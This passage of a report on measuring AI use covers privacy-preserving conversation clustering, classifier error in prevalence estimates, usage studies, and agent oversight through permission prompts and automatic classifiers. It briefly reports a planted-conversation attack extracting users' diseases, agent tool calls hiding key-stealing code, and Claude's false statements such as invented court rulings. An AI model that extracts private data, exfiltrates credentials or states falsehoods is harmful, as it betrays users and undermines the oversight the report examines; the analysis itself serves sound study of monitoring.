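The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting that added noise to 300 at the strongest. Yet a model that compared the descriptions preferred the private ones in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because a few common keywords produce a tidier description. That is little comfort to someone looking for risks, because Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. New forms of misuse usually start as small topics, and these seem the most vulnerable because the same amount of noise affects a cluster of 60 conversations far more than one of 60,000.

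The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. If Marta discussed her illness in 30 conversations, their possible effects would add up, so an ε of 5 for each would become 150 for all 30.

Even a formally weak guarantee made the attack with planted conversations less reliable. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked this system with ε set to 25 and Claude models, 48% of the diseases the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. With ε at 50 the figure rose to 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%.

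Google already uses differential privacy for some AI features that run on people's own devices. *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Tandon, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads the data inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that even its operator cannot look into. Outsiders can verify which software runs there, and only noisy totals leave it. Slides by Tandon give an ε of 1 for discovering new labels, a limit that covers everything a user contributes. The system runs a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory still make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, which might read the conversations more accurately.

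## How classification errors distort a reported rate

Clusters and fixed categories are both reported as percentages, which can differ widely for the same conversations depending on whether messages, conversations or users are counted. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month, and 100 of them send two messages about being in distress. Distress is the topic of 200 messages out of 100,000, or 0.2%, but 10% of users mention it. If everyone splits their messages across ten conversations, and each distressed user sends both messages in the same one, the topic appears in 1% of conversations.

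All three figures are correct, and they suit different purposes. A provider needs the share of messages to estimate how many answers its crisis safeguards will have to handle, and the share of users to estimate how many people a bad answer could affect.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports shares of both messages and users. More than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, but one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about it every week. The share of users also depends on the period measured. More than 40 million people ask on any given day, about 5% of those users, because far more people have a health question once a week than every day.

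Counting users rather than messages also changes the figures for much rarer topics. Platformer reports OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's figure for messages, 0.01%.

### False alarms in a rare category

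At such low rates, the classifier's mistakes can outnumber the cases it is looking for. Researchers describe its accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true prevalence and q is the share of messages the classifier flags, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

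The first part of the sum is the true cases it catches, and the second part is the false alarms.

Suppose 0.05% of messages show signs of a mental health emergency, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The table shows how it would classify a million messages, with the false alarms rounded.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 450 | 50 | 500 |
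| No emergency | 1,000 | 998,500 | 999,500 |
| All messages | 1,450 | 998,550 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.145% of messages, nearly three times the true rate, and only about 31% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies almost 99.9% of messages correctly. There are about 2,000 ordinary messages for every emergency, so even a small error rate on ordinary messages produces more flags than the emergencies do. If the true rate were 5%, the same classifier would flag about 4.6% of messages, and about 98% of its flags would be correct.

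*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) concludes that for rare violations, the false positive rate matters far more than missed cases. In its example, false positives add about 200% of the true rate to the reported rate, while missed cases subtract only 10%. Classification errors therefore tend to raise the reported rate of a rare harm.

The paper also found that false positives in its own field were mostly borderline material and seldom harmless, so an inflated figure still reflected a worse experience for users. This finding is less reassuring for mental health, where a classifier may rate a novelist's scene about a suicidal character as borderline even though nobody involved is in danger.

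### Why the correction is fragile

A provider that knows the classifier's error rates can rearrange the formula to find the true prevalence:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for studies that use an AI model as the judge. Researchers label a separate set of examples by hand and use it to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity.

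With the figures above, the numerator is 0.145% − 0.1% = 0.045%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.05%. Because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, a slight error in the specificity can change the result greatly. If the provider believed the specificity was 99.95%, it would calculate a prevalence of about 0.11%, more than twice the true rate. If it believed 99.85%, it would calculate a negative prevalence. An error in the sensitivity has much less effect. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the result only to 0.056%.

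Measuring specificity that precisely requires labeling many messages. Suppose staff label 10,000 ordinary messages and find that the classifier wrongly flagged ten. The estimated false positive rate is 0.1%, but a true rate of 0.05% or 0.18% could easily produce the same result by chance. Across that range, the corrected prevalence runs from about 0.11% to below zero. To estimate the false positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, the provider would need to label around 380,000 ordinary messages. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five emergencies, too few to measure sensitivity.

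The study by McBain and colleagues shows how a real classifier's errors can distort a reported rate. They ran the classifier on 620,699 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of volunteers' chats, and it flagged 4.90% as at least peripherally about mental health. To check it, two reviewers labelled 370 random conversations as related to mental health or not. Against those labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%.

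Putting these figures into the correction gives a prevalence of about −0.1%. A classifier with a specificity of 95% should flag about 5% of conversations even if none concerned mental health. If the specificity were 96%, the corrected rate would be about 1.1%, and a check of 370 conversations is too small to distinguish a specificity of 95% from one of 96%.

The accuracy check probably doesn't match the reported rate either. The published accuracy figures imply that the reviewers counted roughly 10% of their sample as related to mental health, about twice the share the classifier found in the full dataset, so their yes-or-no label may not have meant the same thing as the definition behind the 4.90%. The reviewers also disagreed about 22 conversations, which a third reviewer settled. That is only 6% of the sample, but more than half the number of positive cases.

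McBain and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95%. They explain that the interval covers only sampling error. A reader who takes it as the margin of error for the whole estimate would be badly misled. Adding more conversations would narrow the interval but would not correct any wrong labels.

### When error rates change

The correction also assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the hand-labelled examples as on the traffic under study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates to compare different models. Suppose an old model and its successor both give a harmful answer in 0.05% of messages, but the successor's more dramatic style raises the classifier's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%. If the provider corrects both results with the old error rates, it will find 0.05% for the old model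 and about 0.11% for the new one, and it might delay a release because of a change in style.

This mismatch causes a larger error when the classifier is weak. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is close to 1 for a good classifier. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%, it is 0.3, so dividing by it more than triples any error in the numerator. A strong classifier avoids this, but it can still give a useless result for a rare event, as the example with 99.9% specificity shows.

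Error rates can also differ between topics. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags with Claude's ratings of how concerning conversations were, to find weak spots in the classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged programming questions related to security, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because the personal details in CVs made the requests look like attempts to track someone. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

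If many people began applying for jobs in January, these classifiers could show a rise in misuse that had not happened. Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as the correct answers for this comparison, so it would have missed mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

### Questions that always find a problem

Another source of error in Anthropic Insights is the facets, the questions that Claude answers about every conversation. In August 2026 Anthropic published guidance on interpreting the results that it had written for three outside research teams. In it, Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation contains almost no evidence. For example, if asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down.

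This becomes more serious when the question is about harm. If the question for a facet is what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something to criticise even where it behaved well. Every conversation is then flagged, whatever the true prevalence, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is zero. This makes the denominator of the correction formula zero, and the true rate can't be recovered from the reported one. Anthropic advises researchers to offer an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first.

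Cluster names can also make behaviour seem worse than it was. The prompt for writing them slightly favours descriptions that clearly state harmful behaviour, because Anthropic wanted to avoid missing real harms. Claude also tends to name a problem when it writes them. Agreeing with a user may become "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". A name also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster, so the typical one may be much milder. A cluster of 2,000 conversations named "uncritical sycophancy" does not necessarily contain 2,000 cases of sycophancy.

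A manual check of 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters found that roughly 3% of conversations were in the wrong cluster. Many of these errors were subtle, such as placing a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. An error rate of 3% hardly affects the description of a large cluster, but it can matter for a small one. If 3% of a 10,000-conversation cluster about fiction belonged in a cluster about threats, those 300 conversations could outnumber the ones already in the threats cluster.

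Clusters also change from run to run, partly because Claude may describe the same behaviour in different words. This can split one topic across several clusters, and several small topics can end up in one cluster. The system also merges some clusters that are too small to publish. A cluster that shrinks from 2% to 1% between two model releases may therefore have split in two.

Anthropic's advice to measure prevalence with fixed categories is sound, partly because researchers can write down what belongs in a fixed category, label examples by hand and estimate the error rates. They can hardly do this for a cluster whose boundaries change with every run.

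Fixed categories still depend on good wording. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams had to test theirs on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from the Oxford team because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Since questions that work on WildChat can fail on other traffic, the accuracy that OpenAI's researchers measured on WildChat may not carry over fully to ChatGPT's traffic.

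### Health in the State of the Prompt panel

Even a perfect classifier would give different rates for different definitions. McBain and colleagues' rate for WildChat fell 23-fold, from 4.90% to 0.21%, mainly because they narrowed their definition to conversations in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* recruited an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations with researchers. Its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. A language model read the user's messages in each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2%.

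A second analysis found that 22% of conversations were about health. This time a classifier checked whether each conversation involved health, and it counted emotional support as health. If someone with kidney disease asked for a week of dinner recipes, the main subject would probably be cooking, but the second classifier could count the conversation as health too.

Emotional support explains only part of the difference. It made up 20% of the health conversations in the broader analysis, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it, health conversations would still be about 17.6% of the total. The rest of the gap presumably comes mostly from conversations where health was a secondary subject, plus some conversations wrongly classified as health-related.

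The table puts these results beside OpenAI's, in order of size.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share about health |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Messages | More than 5% |
| Rutgers University | Conversations with health as the main subject | 10.2% |
| Rutgers University | Conversations about health, including emotional support | 22% |
| OpenAI | Regular users who ask about healthcare in a given week | 25% |
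| Rutgers University | Panel members with at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject | 49% |

Health looks like a minor topic in the first row and a near-universal one in the last, but the figures don't contradict each other because the unit, definition, period and people all change between rows. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap between 5% and 10.2% comes from counting messages in one case and conversations in the other. Health's rank as the biggest subject also depends on how the list divides subjects. If Rutgers had split health into several subjects, work might have come first.

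Classification errors matter much less here than for emergencies. If the broader Rutgers classifier had the error rates that McBain and colleagues measured for theirs, correcting for them would change 22% to about 21%, because false alarms and missed cases would largely cancel out. The selection of participants is a more serious source of uncertainty, since someone with an embarrassing illness may be less willing to share a year of conversations with a university. The main-subject figure is close to the 10% that Karnam and colleagues found in their 300 donated histories, but those histories also came from volunteers.

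## What people and companies use the models for

Published studies of overall use report very different patterns, which can all be accurate because the products have different customers and the researchers counted different things. ChatGPT's users mostly want advice, information or help with a text, and most of their requests are unrelated to work. Microsoft's M365 Copilot is an office tool. Coding has long made up much of Claude's traffic, and role play makes up a large share of OpenRouter's traffic to open-weight models.

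### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

The usual baseline is the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, who followed ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. By then about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study sampled 1.5 million conversations and that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Programming was a fairly small category. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%, although the number of work messages also grew. At work, people mostly wanted help with writing.

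OpenAI now applies the same classification instructions to a million messages a month and publishes the results as Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files of the version OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. The table shows some of the largest changes and the small rise in practical guidance.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
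|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related messages on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Writing's share of messages fell by a factor of about 1.6, but people still sent more writing requests in 2026 than in 2024 if the total number of messages grew by more than that. For the number of requests for coding help to grow, the total would have had to almost triple.

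The drop in coding help may also reflect a move to another product. Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a programmer who used to paste code into ChatGPT and now works in Codex is no longer counted. Signals alone can't show how much of the drop comes from such moves.

The mix of users also changed. People with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. Some of the shift in topics probably comes from new users, and some from existing users who changed their habits.

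Chatterji and colleagues found that work made up less than 30% of messages by June 2025, but Signals put it at 32.2% fifteen months later. Work use may have recovered, or the two samples may differ in some way that the shared instructions don't correct for. Joining the two series in one graph could therefore make a change of sample look like a change in behaviour.

### Claude, Copilot and OpenRouter

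Anthropic reports on Claude's use in a series called the Economic Index. In January 2026, it found that Claude's traffic still clustered around certain tasks, most of them related to coding. This clustering has since weakened a little. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026).

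Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what Claude produced. The data cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. That understates how much programming people do with Claude, because Anthropic analysed its coding agent, Claude Code, separately. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment.

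Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. A provider can therefore infer less from a customer's job title than it might expect about what the customer does with the model.

Earlier editions each sampled conversations from a single week, but the new one samples them every day. About 35% of chat and Cowork conversations are personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical matters, investments and emotional problems. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A study that sampled only that week would have overstated how often people use Claude for tax.

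Microsoft's data come almost entirely from people at work. Counts and colleagues classified 175,274 prompts to M365 Copilot Chat from one week in February 2026. Looking for information and refining existing text accounted for almost 60% of them, and editing text alone for nearly a quarter. A little over 2% were for casual conversation or entertainment.

In a second analysis, of 105,000 conversations from the same month, the researchers separated what the user was trying to achieve from what Copilot did. The average conversation contained 1.68 work activities on the user's side and 3.26 on Copilot's. For example, someone whose one goal is to choose a supplier may get information, an assessment and a draft email from Copilot. The researchers also compared Copilot use with the work employees do in each industry. Almost half the work activities in consulting did not appear in the Copilot data.

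Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, with topic labels from May 2025 onwards. Coding assistance was popular there too, as was role play, in which the user and the model act out characters in a story. Role play made up a large share of the traffic to open-weight models. Customers may choose these models for role play because some versions refuse fewer requests, but the researchers couldn't check this because they never saw the text.

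The researchers' "Roleplay" category also covers more than role play. OpenRouter labels prompts with a general-purpose Google classifier, and the researchers combined several of its labels into this category, including role-playing games, creative dialogue and everything under "Adult". A question about the rules of a fantasy game would count as role play, and so would a request for sexual material in which nobody plays a character. The researchers also left prompts without a clear category out of most analyses, which raises the share of every remaining category.

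### Why the results differ

OpenRouter measures use in tokens, which makes long conversations look especially important. A model normally keeps no memory between API requests, so the customer's software resends the earlier conversation each time. Suppose a role-play session has 40 exchanges of 300 tokens each. The first request and its answer use 300 tokens, the second 600 and the fortieth 12,000, and all 40 together use 246,000. A request to translate a short text might use 600.

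If there are 100 such translations for every role-play session, role play makes up about 1% of conversations, 29% of user messages and 80% of tokens. OpenRouter's figures are therefore useful for estimating what customers spend on computing, but they are a poor guide to how many people role-play with a model.

The companies also classify different pieces of a conversation. Suppose someone asks one question about a tax rule and then spends nine messages revising a letter to the tax office. OpenAI's method counts one message as seeking information and nine as writing. Microsoft classifies one prompt picked at random, with three others as context, so this conversation has a 90% chance of counting as writing. Anthropic's classifier for the June report identifies the main thing Claude produced, which is the letter, so the question about the tax rule isn't counted.

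Microsoft counted work activities differently. If a conversation contains four activities, each counts as a quarter, so a long and varied conversation weighs no more than a short one.

Two published comparisons try to put the products on a common scale. Counts and colleagues compared Copilot with ChatGPT, using categories similar to OpenAI's. Writing was the most common use of both, but Copilot's users did more problem solving, data analysis and searching for company information, while ChatGPT's did more creative thinking. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts Claude and ChatGPT use into the same 41 broad work activities from O\*NET, the US government's occupational database. The two products look much more alike on that scale. People rarely used either for negotiating, caring for others, directing staff or coordinating a team's work.

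Broad categories produce some of that agreement, since writing a poem and writing a legal brief can both fall under one heading. Finer categories can be hard to apply. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* that many O\*NET tasks combine several actions, so it is often unclear which task a given use of AI belongs to. They split the database's roughly 20,000 tasks into simpler activities and sorted 13,275 AI applications from an online directory into those activities. Image generation was the most common activity, but images and other media are a minor category in ChatGPT's traffic. The results differ because the directory count gives a little-used app the same weight as a popular one.

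### How a new use becomes visible

OpenAI's fixed categories don't include science, so a biologist's request for ChatGPT to shorten an abstract counts as writing. To study scientific research separately, a company has to identify the relevant sessions and design categories for them.

For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic sorted about 207,000 research sessions by task and compared the results with estimates of how researchers spend their time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the sessions came from consumer plans in August and September 2026.

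| Research task | Claude chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. They ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for their results, with data gathering second, so Claude does comparatively little of what they value most. Gathering data often means working with cells or instruments, which a chatbot can't do. The figure for ideas may be low partly because scientists can come up with hypotheses with Claude during sessions that the classifier labels as data analysis. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers, ideas and hypotheses reached 8%.

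Within a day of Anthropic's study, OpenAI published one with a different result. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found that scientists used general-purpose models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

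These studies don't settle whether scientists mostly analyse data or mostly read and write with AI. Liao and colleagues gave each scientist equal weight, whether they sent fifty messages or thousands. Anthropic counted sessions, which gives heavy users more influence, and included Claude Code, which people choose for work that involves programming. Scientists may also use one company's model for their code and another's for their papers.

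All three studies appeared between September and November 2026, well after scientists had begun using these models. For some risks, that delay matters more than the exact ranking of tasks. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask the model what to investigate. A model consistently biased toward certain hypotheses could influence many laboratories before anyone had measured how often scientists ask it for such suggestions.

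For about half a year, outsiders also missed an important change in how people used ChatGPT. According to Rijo, practical guidance has been the largest category of use in every month since March 2025, but nobody outside OpenAI could see this in the company's data until it published its first large study in September 2025. Surveys and online forums might have given hints, but the news was full of coding tools. HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* remarks that a reader of the headlines might have thought everyone was starting to write software with AI. A safety tester who relied on those headlines might have spent months looking for security flaws in generated code and little time on advice about diets and injuries.

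### What use implies about risk

Usage figures help show how many people a failure could reach. In 2025 ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day. If 28% of them asked for practical guidance and one in 100,000 of the answers to those was dangerous, ChatGPT would give about 7,000 dangerous answers a day. The first two numbers come from usage data, but the error rate is invented, and counting topics can't reveal the real one. To estimate the harm, a provider would also need to know how many people followed the dangerous advice and how badly it hurt them.

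A rare use of a model may carry far more risk than a common one. In Anthropic's data, recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and they carry little risk. Requests for help with a dangerous pathogen are presumably far rarer, but a single useful answer could do great harm.

Usage data can suggest where people will struggle to notice a mistake. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from US users and found that 16.8% of work messages were about tasks associated with an occupation other than the user's own. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%. OpenAI presents this as an expansion of what workers can do, citing a small-business owner who can now review a contract alone. The owner is also less likely than a lawyer to spot a missing clause. Even an imperfect review may reduce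 the risk if the owner would otherwise have signed without one, but the messages don't show what users would have done without the model.

### The Stanford study of consequential tasks

Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab tried to measure the stakes directly in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). They were one of the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot and studied 249,834 conversations from consumer plans on Claude.ai, dated 25 April to 9 May 2026.

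For each conversation, a model judged whether the user could undo the result, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. It then placed the task in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Definition | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Private, fully reversible, no lasting consequences | 20% |
| Operational | Moderate stakes, partly reversible or limited to an internal team | 24% |
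| Consequential | Affects outsiders, is hard to undo, or has a high internal financial or operational impact | 44% |
| High stakes | Irreversible, or has a major public, financial or legal impact | 12% |

The top two tiers, consequential and high-stakes tasks, make up 56% of the conversations that contained a task the model could rate. Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations, which is too broad because 34% of all conversations contained no such task. As a share of all conversations, the two tiers come to about 37%, and high-stakes tasks alone to about 8%, which are still large shares for a general-purpose chatbot.

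The definition of "consequential" is also broad, because a task needs to meet only one of the conditions and many ordinary texts affect someone outside the user's team. A job application or an advertisement could qualify, as could a contract worth millions. The ranking of subjects seems more informative. On a scale from 0 (ephemeral) to 3 (high stakes), legal and financial guidance averaged 2.14, business support 1.75, software development 1.37 and academic coursework 1.06.

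Personal health and lifestyle had an average score of only 1.19, below creative content. A large number of harmless questions about workouts could keep the average low despite a small number of dangerous ones about drug doses. A provider that set its priorities by the average would neglect the dangerous questions.

The test of the classifier was also weak. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand. The model's answers matched their labels 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until all ten matched. They therefore measured the final accuracy on the same examples they had used to make the revisions. Even on ten new examples, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. A further run on 10,000 conversations showed that the answers were spread across the categories, but not that they were correct.

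Shao and colleagues contrast their finding with two earlier studies from 2025. One, by Kim and colleagues, suggested that people prefer to use AI for tasks with little accountability. The other, by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, suggested that people adjust their trust in algorithms to the stakes. The new finding doesn't necessarily contradict either. Suppose an office has 1,000 consequential tasks and 100 trivial ones, and the staff use Claude for 5% of the consequential tasks and 30% of the trivial ones. They clearly prefer to hand over trivial tasks, yet 50 of their 80 conversations are about consequential ones. To test for a preference, the researchers would also need data on the tasks people did without Claude.

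"Delegating" may also be too strong a word, because the person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. This was most common for presentations (59%) and rare for personal medical guidance (5%). But a person can direct a whole conversation about medication without being able to tell whether the answers are correct.

People were more careful when the stakes were higher, up to a point. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But the share who substantially reworked it peaked at 60% for consequential tasks and dropped to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues first interpret this shift as closer scrutiny and later warn that it might weaken human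 oversight. Both readings fit the data, since someone who asks for an explanation of a contract clause may be checking it or may not know how to improve it.

The care people took also varied by place. Across 19 countries, users in countries with higher government AI readiness scores more often asked Claude to help them understand its output and less often used the output unchanged. Claude taught users at about the same rate everywhere. This hints that the same model may carry different risks for different users, but the sample of countries was small and only one correlation was clearly beyond chance.

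The researchers also found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, in almost half of all conversations. Vague requests that Claude then misread caused 42% of it. False statements by Claude caused only about 8%, but a false statement counts as friction only if it gets in the user's way. The 8% therefore excludes cases where, for example, a user believes an invented court ruling and copies it into a letter without any difficulty.

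## What agents do and how much supervision they get

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. If a chatbot invents a court ruling, the user still has to copy it into a letter and send it, but an agent with access to the user's email can send the letter itself. Agents also leave a more detailed record than chatbots.

### What an agent's record contains

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's checkout page crashes. The model can't open files or run programs itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run these tests". Software on the developer's computer carries out the request and returns the result. The model keeps writing tool calls this way until it stops with an answer or a question. A turn is everything from the developer's message to that answer or question.

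The agent's record contains the message and the answer, as a chat record would, along with the tool calls, their results and the time each step took. If an action needed permission, the record shows whether the developer granted it or had turned off permission requests. It also shows whether the developer interrupted the agent.

Records of agent use consist mostly of exchanges between the model and its tools. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed 13 million sessions from June 2026 with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft's office product. The sessions contained 761 million model calls, about 59 per session, with nearly one tool execution per call.

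Outside researchers can study a much smaller public collection. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their code on GitHub and agreed to have their work with agents logged. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More than 45% of the tool calls were shell commands, which can do nearly anything the computer's user can.

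### How Anthropic scored autonomy and risk

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code and Anthropic's API. In Claude Code, the company can follow a session from start to finish. The API carries traffic from thousands of customers' agents, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed 998,481 API tool calls individually.

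Claude read each call with the conversation up to that point and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy score is low if the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions and high if it seems to be working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. The table shows some of the clusters at the extremes.

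| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

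Anthropic did not define each level of the scales, so the scores are useful only for comparing actions. A risk score of 2.2 seems low for trading with real money, but Anthropic can't tell whether anyone executed the trades. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, though a real attack using an agent could look the same.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8%.

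Irreversible calls made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 calls. The share of tasks with at least one such call could be much higher, because a task can include many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would make the share of affected tasks smaller. Anthropic can't calculate that share because it can't group the calls into tasks.

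### Running time, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers with smaller tasks may have caused the fall. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the public sessions, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

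Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt.

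The comparison does not prove that experience changed anyone's habits. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start. They may also have interrupted it more because they gave it harder tasks.

### What a human approval is worth

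Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests by reflex, which would make manual approval a less reliable form of supervision. The 97% approval rate alone can't show that they do, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe.

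An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. But the decline supports a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers. The study proposes that people review requests less closely as the number grows.

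If real users catch only about one dangerous command in seven, then human involvement in 73% of tool calls protects much less than it seems to. Many people have also stopped reviewing commands. According to Anthropic's August post, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans have used an automatic classifier by default. It checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In the experiment it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was promoting this product when it published the comparison, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The new default also means that automatic approval no longer measures trust and can't be compared with earlier data, because new users who never approve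 a command by hand may just have kept the default setting.

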